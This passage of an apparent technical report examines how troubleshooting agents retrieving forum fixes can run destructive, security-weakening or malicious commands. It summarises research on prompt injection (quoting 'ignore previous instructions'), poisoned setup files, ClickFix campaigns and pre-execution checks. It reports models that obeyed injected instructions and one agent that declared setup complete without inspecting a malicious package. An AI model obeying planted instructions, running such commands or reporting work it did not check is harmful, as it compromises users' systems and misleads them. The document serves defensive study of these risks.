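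The thread's second-ranked answer, with 262 points, recommends installing Y-PPA-Manager, a graphical program, from a third-party repository. In May 2020 a reader commented that the repository returned "404 Not Found" for Ubuntu 20.10, then still in development. An agent that reads only the score would miss this problem. It can check whether the repository has packages for 24.04 before adding it.

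The agent still can't tell from this whether it should trust the key. In 2015, a reader asked how to verify a key, since someone who had tampered with the repository could sign it with their own key. Another replied that people usually compare the key's ID or fingerprint, a longer identifier calculated from the key. But the ID in the error message comes from the repository the agent is trying to verify, so the agent needs to get the fingerprint from a source it already trusts, such as the software maker's website.

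## Honest fixes that damage or weaken a system

Commands such as `chmod -R 777` often remove the error but leave the system worse off, even when they are current and suit the machine. People mostly post them to help.

### What well-meant commands can do

Some commands destroy data. In November 2010, Saputra asked on Ask Ubuntu how to fix an error about a locked file, in a thread titled *Unable to lock the administration directory (/var/lib/dpkg/) is another process using it?*. In a December 2018 copy of the thread, an answer with 101 points suggests `sudo fuser -cuk /var/lib/dpkg/lock` to close whatever program is using the file. The option `-k` kills processes, but `-c` widens the search from that file to the whole file system containing it. On many machines the command therefore kills nearly every program, and any unsaved work is lost. One reader wrote that it "crashed my entire server".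 The answer warns that this can happen, but a later answer copied the command without the warning and reported that it "works fine".

Other commands loosen permissions. `sudo chmod 666 /var/run/docker.sock` is a common fix for the "permission denied" error that Docker gives ordinary users. Docker's background service runs as root and receives commands through that file. After the change, any account on the machine can use Docker to start a container with access to the entire disk, which amounts to root access.

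A fix can also turn off a security check. When git, a program for downloading and tracking source code, can't confirm a server's identity, it reports an error. Running `git config --global http.sslVerify false` removes the error, but git then no longer checks the identity of any server it contacts over HTTPS, so someone who controls the network could send different code. The error's cause may have been as minor as a wrong system clock.

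Adding a software source creates a risk that comes later and continues long after the user has forgotten the original error. `sudo add-apt-repository ppa:webupd8team/y-ppa-manager` adds the repository for Y-PPA-Manager, the program recommended in the missing-key thread. The repository may be honest, but apt will normally accept a newer version of any package from it, including system packages, and run the package's installation scripts as root.

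`curl -fsSL <address> | sudo bash` downloads a script and runs it as root without showing it first. Many software makers publish installation instructions in this form. A post that recommends this command contains only the script's address, so the votes and comments may refer to an older script than the one the server sends today.

### Deleting the lock file

Saputra's error began with "Could not get lock /var/lib/dpkg/lock". The top answer, with 757 points, uses `sudo rm` to delete that file and two similar ones. It starts with a warning that this is a last resort and can break the system, but an agent that extracts only the commands loses the warning. The third answer, with 188 points, gives a command to delete the file without any warning. The advice to try again in a few minutes has only 75 points.

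Apt-get uses dpkg to unpack and set up packages. Dpkg keeps a database under `/var/lib/dpkg` of which packages are installed and how far each installation has got. A program has to take the lock before changing the database, because if two programs changed it at once, one could overwrite the other's entries.

The lock is a record in the kernel that a particular process has locked the file. The kernel drops this record when the process ends, but the file stays on the disk. Klode, one of apt's developers, explained to a user in *Comment 2 for bug 1270541* that lock files "do not lock anything by being present".

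Suppose Ubuntu's automatic updater is installing security updates when an agent deletes the lock files. KernelHost's *Fixing the apt error "Could not get lock"*, a guide from a hosting company, describes what happens next:

1. The updater keeps its lock on the deleted file, which continues to exist for as long as the updater has it open.
2. The agent runs apt-get again. Apt-get finds no file with that name, so it creates a new one and locks it successfully.
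3. Both programs now write to the database, unpack files and run installation scripts at the same time.

This can leave packages half configured, or leave a database that dpkg can no longer read.

Deleting the file is harmless if no process holds the lock, but then it is also pointless. On the Debian Wiki, the maintainers of dpkg, which Ubuntu also uses, call deletion "never a correct solution". KernelHost allows it once no process is running, in case a lock has been left behind. The maintainers' position is more convincing, because a lock can't outlive its process. In *How do I fix a "Could not get lock /var/lib/dpkg/lock" problem?*, an old support thread on Launchpad, a user checks the file with fuser, gets no output and deletes it anyway, which by Klode's account can't have unlocked anything.

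The answers that recommend deleting the lock file probably got some of their votes from people whose updater had finished while they were reading the thread. Running apt-get again would have worked for them even if they had deleted nothing. Other voters may have deleted a lock that was in use and happened to avoid damage.

A read-only command tells the cases apart:

`sudo lsof /var/lib/dpkg/lock-frontend /var/lib/dpkg/lock`

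Lsof lists the processes that have the files open. (The first file is a second lock, which Ubuntu added in 2018.) If a line starts with `unattended` and has an entry such as `5uW`, where the W stands for a write lock, the updater is running. If lsof lists no process, the agent can normally just run apt-get again. KernelHost mentions two complications that the harness needs to allow for. Lsof returns an error code when it finds nothing, so a harness may report the good result as a failed command. And if someone has already deleted the file, lsof can't find the old process by the file's name, so the agent should also check the list of running processes.

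If a process does hold the lock, the agent should usually wait. KernelHost considers ten to thirty minutes normal for automatic updates, and new lines in `/var/log/apt/term.log` show that the update is still progressing. The command `apt-get -o DPkg::Lock::Timeout=600 install gedit` waits up to ten minutes for the lock. In KernelHost's tests on Ubuntu 22.04 and 24.04, this option worked for both locks in `/var/lib/dpkg` but not for the one on the package lists, so `apt-get update` still failed immediately.

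Agents that set up new servers are especially likely to run into the lock, because cloud machines often start updating themselves at first boot. A question on the hosting company DigitalOcean's site, *the lock file var lib dpkg lock frontend still exists*, describes a setup script that hit the lock on a new Ubuntu 20.04 server.

A frozen process is harder to deal with. The second answer in Saputra's thread recommends killing a stuck apt-get but warns that killing dpkg itself can corrupt the database. The dpkg maintainers would rather users kill even an active dpkg than delete its lock, because they designed dpkg to survive a sudden stop. Running `sudo dpkg --configure --pending` afterwards completes the unfinished installations.

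The second lock fixed a flaw in the old arrangement. Klode explains in *dpkg frontend locking* that apt had to release its lock each time it started dpkg, so another program could take the lock in between and make an installation fail halfway. Apt now holds the new lock throughout, and dpkg's *Frontend Interfaces* tells other package managers to do the same.

The top answer, at least in the 2018 copy, doesn't delete `lock-frontend`, so on a current release its commands no longer bypass that lock when an updater holds it. But an agent could easily apply the same idea to the new file name. The current error message should discourage this, since it includes the name of the process holding the lock and a warning that removing the file "is not a solution and may break your system". If the agent cuts the message down to a search query before the model has read it, the model could miss that warning.

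### Insecure advice on Stack Overflow

Most research on harmful but well-meant answers concerns program code. In 2016, Acar and colleagues gave 54 Android developers programming tasks and limited some of them to one source of help. Those limited to Stack Overflow wrote less secure code than those limited to the official documentation or to books, though the documentation group's code worked less often. Of the 139 threads that participants opened, 17 percent contained secure code. In 2017, Fischer and colleagues searched 1.3 million Android apps and found security-related code from Stack Overflow in 15.4 percent of them. Of the apps with such code, 97.9 percent had at least one insecure snippet.

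Studies of answers in general found much lower rates. Rahman and colleagues reported in 2019 that 7.1 percent of 44,966 Python answers contained an insecure practice. The share was 9.8 percent among accepted answers, so accepted answers were no safer. Verdi and colleagues found only 69 vulnerable snippets among 72,483 in C++. The rates differ partly because Fischer and colleagues looked only at code for tasks such as encryption, where mistakes are common, and counted an app if it had a single insecure snippet.

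These figures are out of date, since Jallow and Bugiel got different results for four of the six studies they repeated. None of the figures covers shell commands, and nobody appears to have published a comparable rate for Ask Ubuntu. The Python figure is a poor substitute because a command like `sudo chmod 666 /var/run/docker.sock` weakens a system even though it contains no programming mistake and does what its author intended.

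### Whether models notice

An agent's model could catch a harmful command if it noticed the side effects without being asked. In 2025, Sajadi and colleagues gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 two sets of 150 questions containing insecure code. Somebody on Stack Overflow had pointed out the security problem in each question in the first set. Nobody had done so for the second set, and the researchers rewrote its code so that the models were less likely to recognize it from training. GPT-4 warned about 60 questions in the first set and 25 in the second. The three models' average warning rate fell from 30 to 13.7 percent. The two sets also contained different flaws, so memory of the training data may not explain the whole drop. Still, an agent should not count on its model to warn about a flaw that nobody has discussed.

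One of the questions asked why a Python script was adding stray characters to web addresses. The script also contained `verify=False`, which turns off the same kind of check as the git command does. All three models fixed the stray characters, but none mentioned the disabled check.

Sajadi and colleagues then took 50 questions that had produced no warnings, 25 from each set, and added "Address security vulnerabilities" to the prompt. GPT-4 warned about 19 questions from the first set but only 6 from the second. When they instead added the findings of CodeQL, a program that scans code for known kinds of flaw, it addressed 24 from the first set and 20 from the second. Specific findings thus worked much better than a general instruction. With the extra instruction, though, four of the 50 responses dealt with the security problem but did not answer the user's question.

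The test is out of date, and it used questions about code, whereas an agent with root privileges has to judge commands it is about to run.

### Searching for objections

Mukherjee and Hellendoorn (2025), in *SOSecure*, use Stack Overflow to find problems in code that a model has already written. They collected 43,338 answers for Python and 2,000 for C, each with at least one comment containing a word such as "vulnerable" or "deprecated". Their system uses BM25 to find answers with code similar to the model's. It then shows the model the top results with their comments, and the model can revise its code or leave it alone. They also tried embeddings, but BM25 worked better because many warnings concern an exact name or option.

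In *Inference-Time Safety For Code LLMs Via Retrieval-Augmented Revision*, Mukherjee and Hellendoorn (2026) tested the system on model-written code that scanners had flagged. The table shows the percentage of flagged problems that the scanners no longer reported after revision. LMSys contains code from real conversations with chatbots, and the other two sets come from prompts designed to test security.

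| Test set | Prompt only | Prompt names the type of flaw | With forum discussions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALLM | 49.1 | 58.5 | 71.7 |
| LLMSecEval | 56.5 | 69.6 | 91.3 |
| LMSys | 37.5 | 45.8 | 96.7 |

On LMSys, asking the model to revise its code without discussions fixed 41.2 percent, so the comments accounted for most of the improvement. The scanners found no new flaws in the revised code. However, Mukherjee and Hellendoorn didn't systematically test whether the code still worked, and checked only ten samples per set by hand. Some retrieved discussions were out of date and recommended versions of an encryption protocol that experts have since retired. It isn't clear which model produced the results, because the 2025 paper names gpt-4o-mini and the 2026 paper names GPT-4.

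The papers' main example casts some doubt on what the scores measure. A user asks for a web application that runs whatever Bash command a visitor sends. The model passes the visitor's text to a shell with the option `shell=True`, and a retrieved comment warns that this allows command injection, in which an attacker adds extra commands. The revised code splits the text into words and runs it without a shell. The scanner reports no problem with this version, but a visitor can still run any program on the server that the application's account can run, because the user asked for an application that runs visitors' commands.

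A troubleshooting agent could use the same kind of search. Before running `sudo fuser -cuk /var/lib/dpkg/lock`, the agent could look for posts containing `fuser -cuk` and find reports from readers whose machines crashed. The search would find nothing for a command that nobody had complained about, so the agent would need other checks too.

### When the agent stops at the first success

Many agents try one fix after another until the error disappears. This favors harmful fixes even if the agent has no preference for them. A careful fix for "Permission denied" works only if the agent has identified the cause, such as a wrong owner or a missing group membership, while `chmod -R 777` removes the error in all of those cases.

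As an invented example, suppose that 80 percent of the available fixes are careful and remove the error 30 percent of the time, while the other 20 percent are blunt and remove it 90 percent of the time. If the agent picks fixes at random until one works, the chance that it ends up with a blunt one is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43 percent

The stopping rule alone has more than doubled the share of blunt fixes. People who ask questions on forums often follow the same rule when they accept an answer, so blunt fixes may already be overrepresented in the posts an agent finds.

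The harm also tends to come too late for the agent to connect it with the fix. After `git config --global http.sslVerify false`, the download works and nothing looks wrong until someone tampers with a later download. If the agent deletes the lock files during a security update, gedit may install normally, and the agent reports success. It will miss any packages the collision left half installed unless it also runs `sudo dpkg --audit` to list them.

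## Malicious commands posted as fixes

Attackers can write forum answers. In May 2024, an attacker used Stack Overflow to promote a malicious Python package. Since late 2025, others have put malicious commands into guides to routine Mac maintenance.

### The pytoileur package

Python programmers get most add-on packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), where anyone can publish one. Someone opened a PyPI account on 25 May 2024 and used it a few days later to publish pytoileur, a malicious package with the description "Cool package". According to Sonatype's *PyPI Crypto-Stealer Targets Windows Users, Revives Malware Campaign* (2024), a Stack Overflow user whose account was about two days old was telling people with debugging problems to install it. The user did this at least three times, according to IT Brew's *Malicious Python packages advertised in Stack Overflow, report finds*, and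 the package was unrelated to the questions.

Installing the package was enough to cause harm, because Python's installer, pip, ran the package's setup script. The malicious code came after a very long run of spaces on one line of the script, so a reader who didn't scroll sideways would miss it. The code downloaded a Windows program that stole data from browsers and from cryptocurrency and payment services. That program wouldn't normally run on Ubuntu, but a setup script can download a Linux program just as easily.

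Sonatype, which sells software security tools, found pytoileur with an automated scan of the code in new packages and alerted PyPI. By then it had 264 downloads. PyPI's maintainers withdrew one version on 28 May, but the attacker uploaded another that did the same thing, and The Hacker News (2024) reported 316 downloads. Stack Overflow removed the posts and suspended the account. In these accounts, the forum's votes and comments did not prompt the alert.

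The download counts don't show how many people the attacker reached. PyPI's *Malware Distribution and Domain Abuse* (2024), a post about a different malicious package with 116 downloads, explains that many downloads come from servers that copy every package, from security researchers and from PyPI's own checks. Nobody knows how many of pytoileur's downloads came from readers of the Stack Overflow posts.

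This was a crude attempt, and an agent that checked whether the package was related to the error should have rejected it. A more careful attacker could hide a harmful step in a fix that works. The attacker could also write the question, posting a rare error message from one account and answering it from another. An agent searching for that error would find an exact match with an accepted answer and few other posts to compare it with. Nobody appears to have reported such a thread on Ask Ubuntu.

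PyPI advises people to pause when someone they don't know well recommends an install command. Nearly every forum answer comes from a stranger, so an agent needs a more specific rule.

### Searches for Mac help

Recorded Future's *ClickFix Campaigns Targeting Windows and macOS* (2026) describes ClickFix, a method in which attackers persuade people to run a malicious command by presenting it as the fix for a made-up error or as a check that the user is human. In the Mac campaigns, the problem was often a real need for more disk space.

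The security company Huntress investigated one infection in December 2025. Huntress' *AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* reconstructs it:

1. A Mac user searched Google for "Clear disk space on macOS".
2. Two results near the top led to shared conversations on the real websites of ChatGPT and Grok, two AI chatbots. An attacker had created the ChatGPT conversation and made it public.
3. The conversation gave numbered steps and a command for the Mac's Terminal, which it described as safe.
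4. The user pasted the command. Part of it was in an encoded form that hid the address of a script, which the command downloaded and ran.
5. The script asked for the system password, checked it in the background and used it to get root privileges.
6. It installed a program that collected saved passwords and cryptocurrency wallets and started again after every reboot.

Huntress got similar results for several other wordings of the search. The Eclectic Light Company's *How online search and AI can install malware* repeated the attack on a virtual Mac and noted some warning signs. The command was partly unreadable, the password prompt had the wrong wording, and the password appeared on the screen as it was typed. The malicious link was an advertisement, and Google stopped showing it before the article was finished.

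Other campaigns followed the same pattern. The Hacker News (2026) describes one from December 2025 in which attackers bought ads for searches such as "how to clean up your Mac" and sent people to shared ChatGPT conversations. Sophos, the security company that found it, considers this an update of an older trick, in which attackers put malicious links in fake forum threads. From December 2025 to March 2026, Recorded Future tracked fake Apple help pages about freeing up storage. Objective-See reports that in February 2026, the top sponsored result for common Mac questions was a malicious page, published through Anthropic's Claude, that more than 15,000 people had seen. Malwarebytes' *Fake Claude search results lure Mac users into ClickFix attack* (2026) reports that by May, attackers were disguising shared Claude chats as installation instructions or Apple Support guides.

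### If an agent had done the search

All these victims were people, and the malware targeted Macs. An agent troubleshooting the same problem would be safer in some ways and more exposed in others.

A troubleshooting agent may never see the ads, since a search service for programs can return results without them. It can also instantly decode the hidden part of a command, then download the script and read it without running it, which few people looking for disk space would do. An agent that doesn't know the password can't type it into a fake prompt. But many cloud servers let the main account use sudo without a password, so a malicious script there could get root privileges without a prompt.

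Protections designed for people may not help an agent. Since version 26.4, macOS can show a warning when a user pastes text into Terminal, according to Apple's *Terminal and script protections*. MacRumors' *Apple Details Terminal Anti-Scam Warning in macOS* (2026) adds that the warning is for people who don't use Terminal regularly and have copied a command from a source such as a website or chat. They can dismiss it with "Paste Anyway". An agent's harness usually passes commands straight to the shell, so nothing gets pasted and the warning probably wouldn't appear. macOS also blocks commands and scripts that contain known malware, according to Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script*, but an attacker can write new malware.

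A list of trusted websites wouldn't have stopped the attacks through shared chats, because the pages were on the chatbots' own sites. Putting Ask Ubuntu on such a list would carry the same risk, since strangers write its content. Scanning pages in advance can also fail. Moonlock's *This ClickFix campaign shows fake software downloads to selected Mac users* (2026) reports a warning from Microsoft about roughly 250 fake download sites that hid from automated security scanners. A site that can detect a scanner could probably detect an agent too and show it a different page.

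An agent can also do more damage than a person. The person in Huntress's case infected one Mac, while an agent that manages a hundred servers might apply a malicious fix to all of them.

### Planted fixes and prompt injection

Suppose an answer about a full disk recommends a cleaning script that also copies the machine's ssh keys to a stranger. The agent runs this planted fix because it is looking for a way to free up space, and a person with the same problem might run it too.

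In a prompt injection attack, someone might reply to an honest answer with a comment telling AI assistants to upload the machine's configuration files before they continue. The comment has nothing to do with the disk, and a person would ignore it. The attack succeeds only if the model treats the comment as an instruction from its user.

A harness can label posts as untrusted text, and developers can train a model to ignore instructions inside such text. These defences may stop the comment, but they do little against the script, because the user has asked the agent to find a fix and the script looks like one. To reject the script, the agent has to find out what it does or where it comes from.

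An experiment by Qu and colleagues, summarised in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026), supports this distinction. Explicit malicious instructions to coding agents never succeeded against strong defences, but the same malicious content got through in 11.6 to 33.5 percent of cases when it was part of documentation that the agent reused.

An attacker can also combine the two methods, for example by posting a malicious script with a hidden instruction to the model not to warn the user.

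### Injection on real web pages

Prompt injection is rare on the public web as a whole. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 typical phrases, such as "ignore previous instructions", then checked the matches and confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. An agent that opened five random pages for every fault would open one of these pages about once in 25,000 faults.

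The sites' own operators placed most of these injections. Users added only 220 (1.8 percent), for instance in forum comments, across 127 pages. Many of the injections in the study were meant to keep programs from copying a site's content, to expose bots or to make them produce nonsense. Khodayari and colleagues also collected examples from two other sources. Of the combined 15,387 injections, only 157 were meant to make the model issue a harmful command, such as one that deletes files or database tables.

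These counts are minimums, because the search missed unusual wordings and most other languages. They also don't include planted fixes, which don't need to contain any of the phrases. An attacker who wants to reach troubleshooting agents would pick pages that match common errors rather than choose at random.

Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) describes a similar search of blogs, forums and comments. Google found mostly pranks, attempts to promote businesses and instructions meant to keep AI systems away. A few pages contained instructions for the reader's AI assistant to delete all the files on the machine, but Google thought these simple attempts were unlikely to succeed. The number of malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google didn't give the counts, so the increase could be a small number of pages.

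Khodayari and colleagues also gave 13 models 100 pages containing injected instructions, each in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9 percent of cases when the page was given as plain text, and in about 1 percent when it was given as HTML code. The smallest models followed it in 8 percent of the plain-text cases. Commercial models such as GPT followed it in 0.6 percent of cases across all formats. In six cases, a model pointed out the injection but followed it anyway.

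Many harnesses convert pages to plain text to save space. This can remove the signs that a passage was invisible to human readers, such as white letters on a white background. A harness could instead drop any text that a browser wouldn't display. The experiment didn't measure how often a troubleshooting agent would obey, because the models only wrote summaries and had no commands to run.

### Twelve attacks through setup instructions

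Bagmar and Saraf tested agents that could run commands. They built small Python projects with working code and changed the setup instructions so that an agent following them would install the wrong package, use an untrusted source or get a version with a known security flaw. Without mentioning security, they then asked each agent to read the project's files, install its dependencies and check that it worked.

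They ran twelve scenarios on nine combinations of harness and model in June 2026. Anthropic's Claude Code ran three Claude models, OpenAI's Codex CLI ran three GPT models, GitHub's Copilot CLI ran two of the Claude models, and the coding tool Cursor chose its own model. An agent counted as catching an attack if it avoided or reported the problem before installing anything. A later warning didn't count, because a package's code can run during installation.

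The table gives the combined results for all nine combinations. A registry is a server that supplies packages, normally PyPI. The untrusted registry has two rows because Bagmar and Saraf tested it at two kinds of address.

| What the project contained | Attacks caught | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 | 99% |
| Misspelling in the project's package list | 270 of 270 | 100% |
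| Misspelling with a reassuring explanation | 234 of 270 | 87% |
| Plausible variant, such as a missing hyphen | 217 of 270 | 80% |
| Different package names in two files | 90 of 90 | 100% |
| 377 misspelled names in one list | 44 of 90 | 49% |
| Internal registry that also supplies a fake copy of a common tool | 55 of 90 | 61% |
| Untrusted registry at an outside web address | 30 of 90 | 33% |
| Untrusted registry at a local address | 17 of 90 | 19% |
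| Registry address hidden in the package list | 25 of 90 | 28% |
| Build file that switches the registry | 30 of 90 | 33% |
| Version with a known security flaw | 0 of 270 | 0% |
| Error message that recommends a package | 90 of 90 | 100% |

The agents caught most of the misspelled names but missed most of the untrusted sources. Bagmar and Saraf suspect this is because the models' training data contains many warnings about misspelled packages, while extra registries are routine in company projects. Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code did far better than the other combinations, catching every attack except the flawed versions. With the local registry, it downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that looked for passwords and access keys. In a run that failed, the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 never opened the package and reported that the setup was complete.

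The harness also made a large difference, even with the same model and the same files:

| Model and attack | Caught in Claude Code | Caught in Copilot CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, registry at a local address | 10 of 10 | 9 of 30 |
| Sonnet 4.6, registry at an outside address | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Sonnet 4.6, build file that switches the registry | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Neither harness is safer in general. Bagmar and Saraf attribute Claude Code's success with the local registry to a pause before each command, and Copilot CLI's success with the outside address to security advice in its built-in prompt. The experiment shows that the harness matters but not why, because switching harnesses changes the pause, the prompt and other features at the same time. No person approved commands in these runs.

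The agents refused the package from the error message because they noticed that the project's own files didn't list it and that the project already contained a module of that name.

### Security prompts and a check before installation

Bagmar and Saraf tested the three GPT models on the hidden registry address with security instructions added to the request. Without these instructions, the models caught none of the 15 attacks. They caught 33 percent with a general instruction to be careful, 87 percent with an instruction to verify names and sources, and 93 percent with an explicit rule about sources other than PyPI. The same models had caught 9 of 30 in the main test without any such instruction, so the general instruction may have had no effect, but the more specific ones clearly helped.

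None of these instructions led the models to reject a version with a known flaw. When Bagmar and Saraf told Sonnet to check versions, it caught 10 out of 10, up from 2. Sajadi and colleagues got a similar result with insecure code. The models seem able to recognize many of these dangers but don't check for them during an installation. In another test, Sonnet installed the malicious package in all ten runs. When asked for a quick security review afterward, it identified the package every time, but the package's code had already run.

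Bagmar and Saraf also wrote a pre-execution check of about 400 lines for Claude Code. It stops a pip installation if the package's name is suspiciously close to a popular one, the package doesn't exist on PyPI or is less than 30 days old, the source is untrusted, or the version has a known flaw. It also looks for registry addresses hidden in package lists and for changes to pip's settings.

The check caught ten of the eleven scenarios its developers tried. It missed the package from the error message, because that package exists on PyPI and looked normal. The models had caught that one every time, so the check and the models each catch attacks the other misses. The check's name and source tests also raised few false alarms, flagging 5 of PyPI's 1,000 most popular packages. But the developers tested the check on the attacks they had built it to stop. It also examines only pip commands, so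 other kinds of command need their own rules. An attacker who knew the rules could look for an installation method that the check ignores.

### From project files to forum answers

The study tested project files, not forum answers. Its results on package sources are the most likely to carry over to Ask Ubuntu, because honest answers there often tell readers to add a third-party repository, as the one about Y-PPA-Manager does. A malicious repository would therefore look as routine as an extra registry does in a Python project. The consequences could be worse, because apt runs installation scripts as root, while the agents in the study installed packages into a separate folder for each project, with the user's permissions.

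Misspelled package names are probably a smaller risk with apt than with pip. Anyone can publish a package on PyPI, but Ubuntu restricts who can publish in its official repositories, so a misspelled name normally produces an error. A misspelling is dangerous if the machine also uses a repository that an attacker controls, or if the answer recommends pip.

It is less clear whether the agents' caution about the error message would carry over to forum answers. Like that message, a forum answer recommends a package that nothing on the machine mentions. But the agents could compare the message with the project's own list of packages, and a broken Ubuntu machine has no list of what its repair will require. Ubuntu's own messages also recommend legitimate packages, for instance when a user types the name of a program that isn't installed, so an agent that refused every such suggestion would fail at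 many simple repairs.

Agents may also trust project files and forum answers differently. The user chose the project and asked the agent to set it up, which gives the agent a reason to follow the project's instructions. A forum answer comes from a stranger, so the agent might be more suspicious of it. But the agent has just searched for a solution to this exact error, and an accepted answer with many votes may look more trustworthy than an unknown project's files. Researchers could test this by putting the same untrusted source in a project file for some runs and in a forum answer for others, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

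## Checking a fix before and after it runs

A harness can apply the same checks to every retrieved fix, whoever posted it. Most of the quick checks that don't change the system come first in the order below, so the harness rejects many bad fixes before they reach the system. Human approval comes late so that the person can see what the earlier checks found.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
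|---|---|---|
| Applicability | Fixes for another release, package or cause | Harmful fixes that suit the machine |
| Reading the command | Deletions, looser permissions, downloads | The contents of scripts and packages |
| Diagnosis or dry run | Wrong diagnoses, unexpected changes | Effects that the rehearsal leaves out |
| Limited privileges | Damage outside the permitted area | Damage inside it |
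| Snapshot | Nothing by itself, but it allows a rollback | Effects on other machines |
| Human approval | Commands that look wrong to the person | Commands that look routine |
| Test of the result | Fixes that fail or don't last | Harm that nobody tests for |
| Rollback | Changes to files and settings | Leaked secrets, sent messages |

Suppose an Ubuntu server can no longer find other computers by name. The command `ping archive.ubuntu.com` fails with "Temporary failure in name resolution", and the agent finds a post that recommends adding `nameserver 1.1.1.1` to the file `/etc/resolv.conf`. That line gives the address of a DNS server, a computer that translates names into network addresses.

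### Whether the fix suits the machine

*Help Without Being Asked* (Liu, He and Zhang, 2026) describes Vigil, a system that answers customers' questions in support chats for ByteDance's cloud platform. Vigil searches documents and answers from earlier chats. Its prompt allows the model to use a reference only if the object (the thing that has the problem), the symptom and the preconditions all match the current case. If the model can't answer, it must reply "Unable to answer".

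For the server, the object is name lookup on Ubuntu, the symptom is the error text, and the preconditions include which program manages `/etc/resolv.conf`. The post may well leave that precondition out, and then the agent has to check the machine and the software's documentation.

Vigil once suggested the wrong fix because its stored answer lacked a precondition. In July 2025, a customer's file upload failed with the code `SignatureDoesNotMatch`. Changing the encoding of the file name solved the problem, and Vigil stored that fix. When a second customer reported the same code, Vigil suggested the same change, but this customer's problem came from a bug in version 2.1.3 of a software library. The stored answer had no version to compare. Vigil later added the missing details.

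Vigil posted about 136,000 answers between March 2025 and January 2026. In a test on 300 support chats, a language model judged 59.1 percent of Vigil's answers correct when Vigil ran on Seed-1.6, the model ByteDance uses for it. Without the knowledge Vigil had collected from earlier chats, 15.4 percent were judged correct. With GPT-5, the figures were 62.4 percent with that knowledge and 38.9 percent without it. Nobody tested Vigil without the matching rule, so we don't know how much the rule contributes.

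Even with the rule, about four in ten answers were wrong. That error rate may be acceptable for Vigil, which doesn't run commands and answers in a chat where a support analyst can correct it, but it would be far too high for an agent with root privileges.

### Reading the command part by part

The agent should next work out what each part of the command does. Suppose the post gives this one:

`echo "nameserver 1.1.1.1" | sudo tee /etc/resolv.conf`

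Here `echo` prints the line, the vertical bar passes it to `tee`, and `tee` writes it to the file. But without the `-a` option, `tee` replaces the whole file instead of adding a line. The agent can learn this from the manual page before it runs the command, and so avoid losing the file's other settings.

Software can do part of this reading. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, present a pre-execution check for shell commands written by language models. CARE receives the command and some facts about the machine's folders and links, but not the user's request or the conversation. It decides as follows:

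1. It puts the command into a standard form without running any of it.
2. It gives the command four scores between 0 and 1, for its structure, what its programs do, which files it touches, and how well it matches 139 known dangerous patterns.
3. It adds the scores together. Structure has a weight of 0.1 and the other three have 0.3 each.
4. It allows the command if the total is below 0.15 and blocks it if the total is 0.35 or more.
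5. In between, it blocks the command if one piece of evidence is strong, such as a write to a protected file. Otherwise it passes the command and the scores to a language model, whose instructions are to block if in doubt.

One dangerous test command set a script to run whenever the shell closed. It scored 0.60 for what its programs do and 0 for everything else, so its total was 0.3 × 0.60 = 0.18. That put it in the middle range, and the language model correctly blocked it.

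The score for files depends on whether the command reads or writes. Reading `/etc/os-release`, which identifies the Linux release, adds little risk, while writing a line to `/etc/profile`, which affects every user's shell, adds a lot. When the researchers removed this score from the version without a language model, detection fell from 75.9 to 52.7 percent. It fell to 42.3 percent when they instead removed the score for what the programs do.

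The main test had 220 dangerous and 329 safe commands. The table compares CARE with three of the alternatives.

| Check | Dangerous commands caught | Safe commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| List of 22 patterns | 17.3% | 0% |
| Language model judging every command | 67.3% | 11.2% |
| Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM | 82.3% | 45.9% |
| CARE without its language model | 75.9% | 1.8% |
| CARE | 75.9% | 0.9% |

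CARE took 2.3 milliseconds per command on average, because it used the language model for only 23 of the 549 commands.

Dangerous commands should be much rarer in normal use than in this test. If 100 of 10,000 commands were dangerous, CARE would block 76 of them and about 90 safe ones, so more than half of the commands it blocked would be safe.

The share of false alarms could be much higher in Ubuntu repair. In three further tests with other commands, CARE blocked 8 to 13 percent of the safe ones, but the researchers had filtered out any that used sudo. Many fixes on Ask Ubuntu need sudo and change files under `/etc`. CARE would probably classify the edit to `/etc/resolv.conf` as suspicious too, and it isn't told that the user asked for a repair.

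CARE is sometimes less safe with its language model than without it. The researchers had a language model write 600 commands from descriptions of attacks, then ran them in isolated containers. Without any check, 74.8 percent ran successfully. CARE reduced this to 52.5 percent with its language model and 37.3 percent without it. The same model wrote the commands and judged the doubtful ones, which may explain some of the difference. For an agent with root privileges, CARE without the language model could be the better choice, despite its extra false alarms.

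CARE also evaluates each command separately, so it can miss harm caused by several commands together. Unlike Bagmar and Saraf's pre-install check, it doesn't examine where a package comes from.

### Read-only diagnosis and dry runs

Before changing anything, the agent should look for evidence against its diagnosis. It can run `ping 1.1.1.1`, which needs no name lookup. If that works, the network is up and the fault is probably in name lookup. If it fails, the whole connection may be down, in which case a different DNS server wouldn't help. Running `ls -l /etc/resolv.conf` shows whether the file is a link to another one. Like the `lsof` check on the lock files, these commands take seconds and change nothing.

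Some programs also offer a dry run, which reports what a command would do without doing it. For example, `apt-get --simulate install gedit` lists the packages that apt-get would install, upgrade or remove, so an agent could see beforehand if a fix would remove many of the desktop's packages. But the simulation doesn't run the packages' installation scripts, so it can't show what those would change.

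For commands without such an option, a harness can run the real command and hold back its changes. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes YoloFS, a file system that does this. The agent sees the files as changed, but YoloFS keeps the changes separate from the original files until the user accepts them. After each command, YoloFS shows the agent which files changed and lets the agent return to an earlier state.

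A test of YoloFS used 11 small projects in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code formatter that deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten projects and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, the agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the remaining three, it saw the changes but considered them normal. In one of these, an installation script reset the project's configuration. This mistake is worrying for a troubleshooting agent because legitimate fixes also change configuration files. The user could still have rejected the changes in all three cases.

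Holding back a command's file changes doesn't stop it from sending messages to other computers. The agent can't take back a secret that a command has already sent, so YoloFS asks the user before a command reads certain files, such as a private ssh key.
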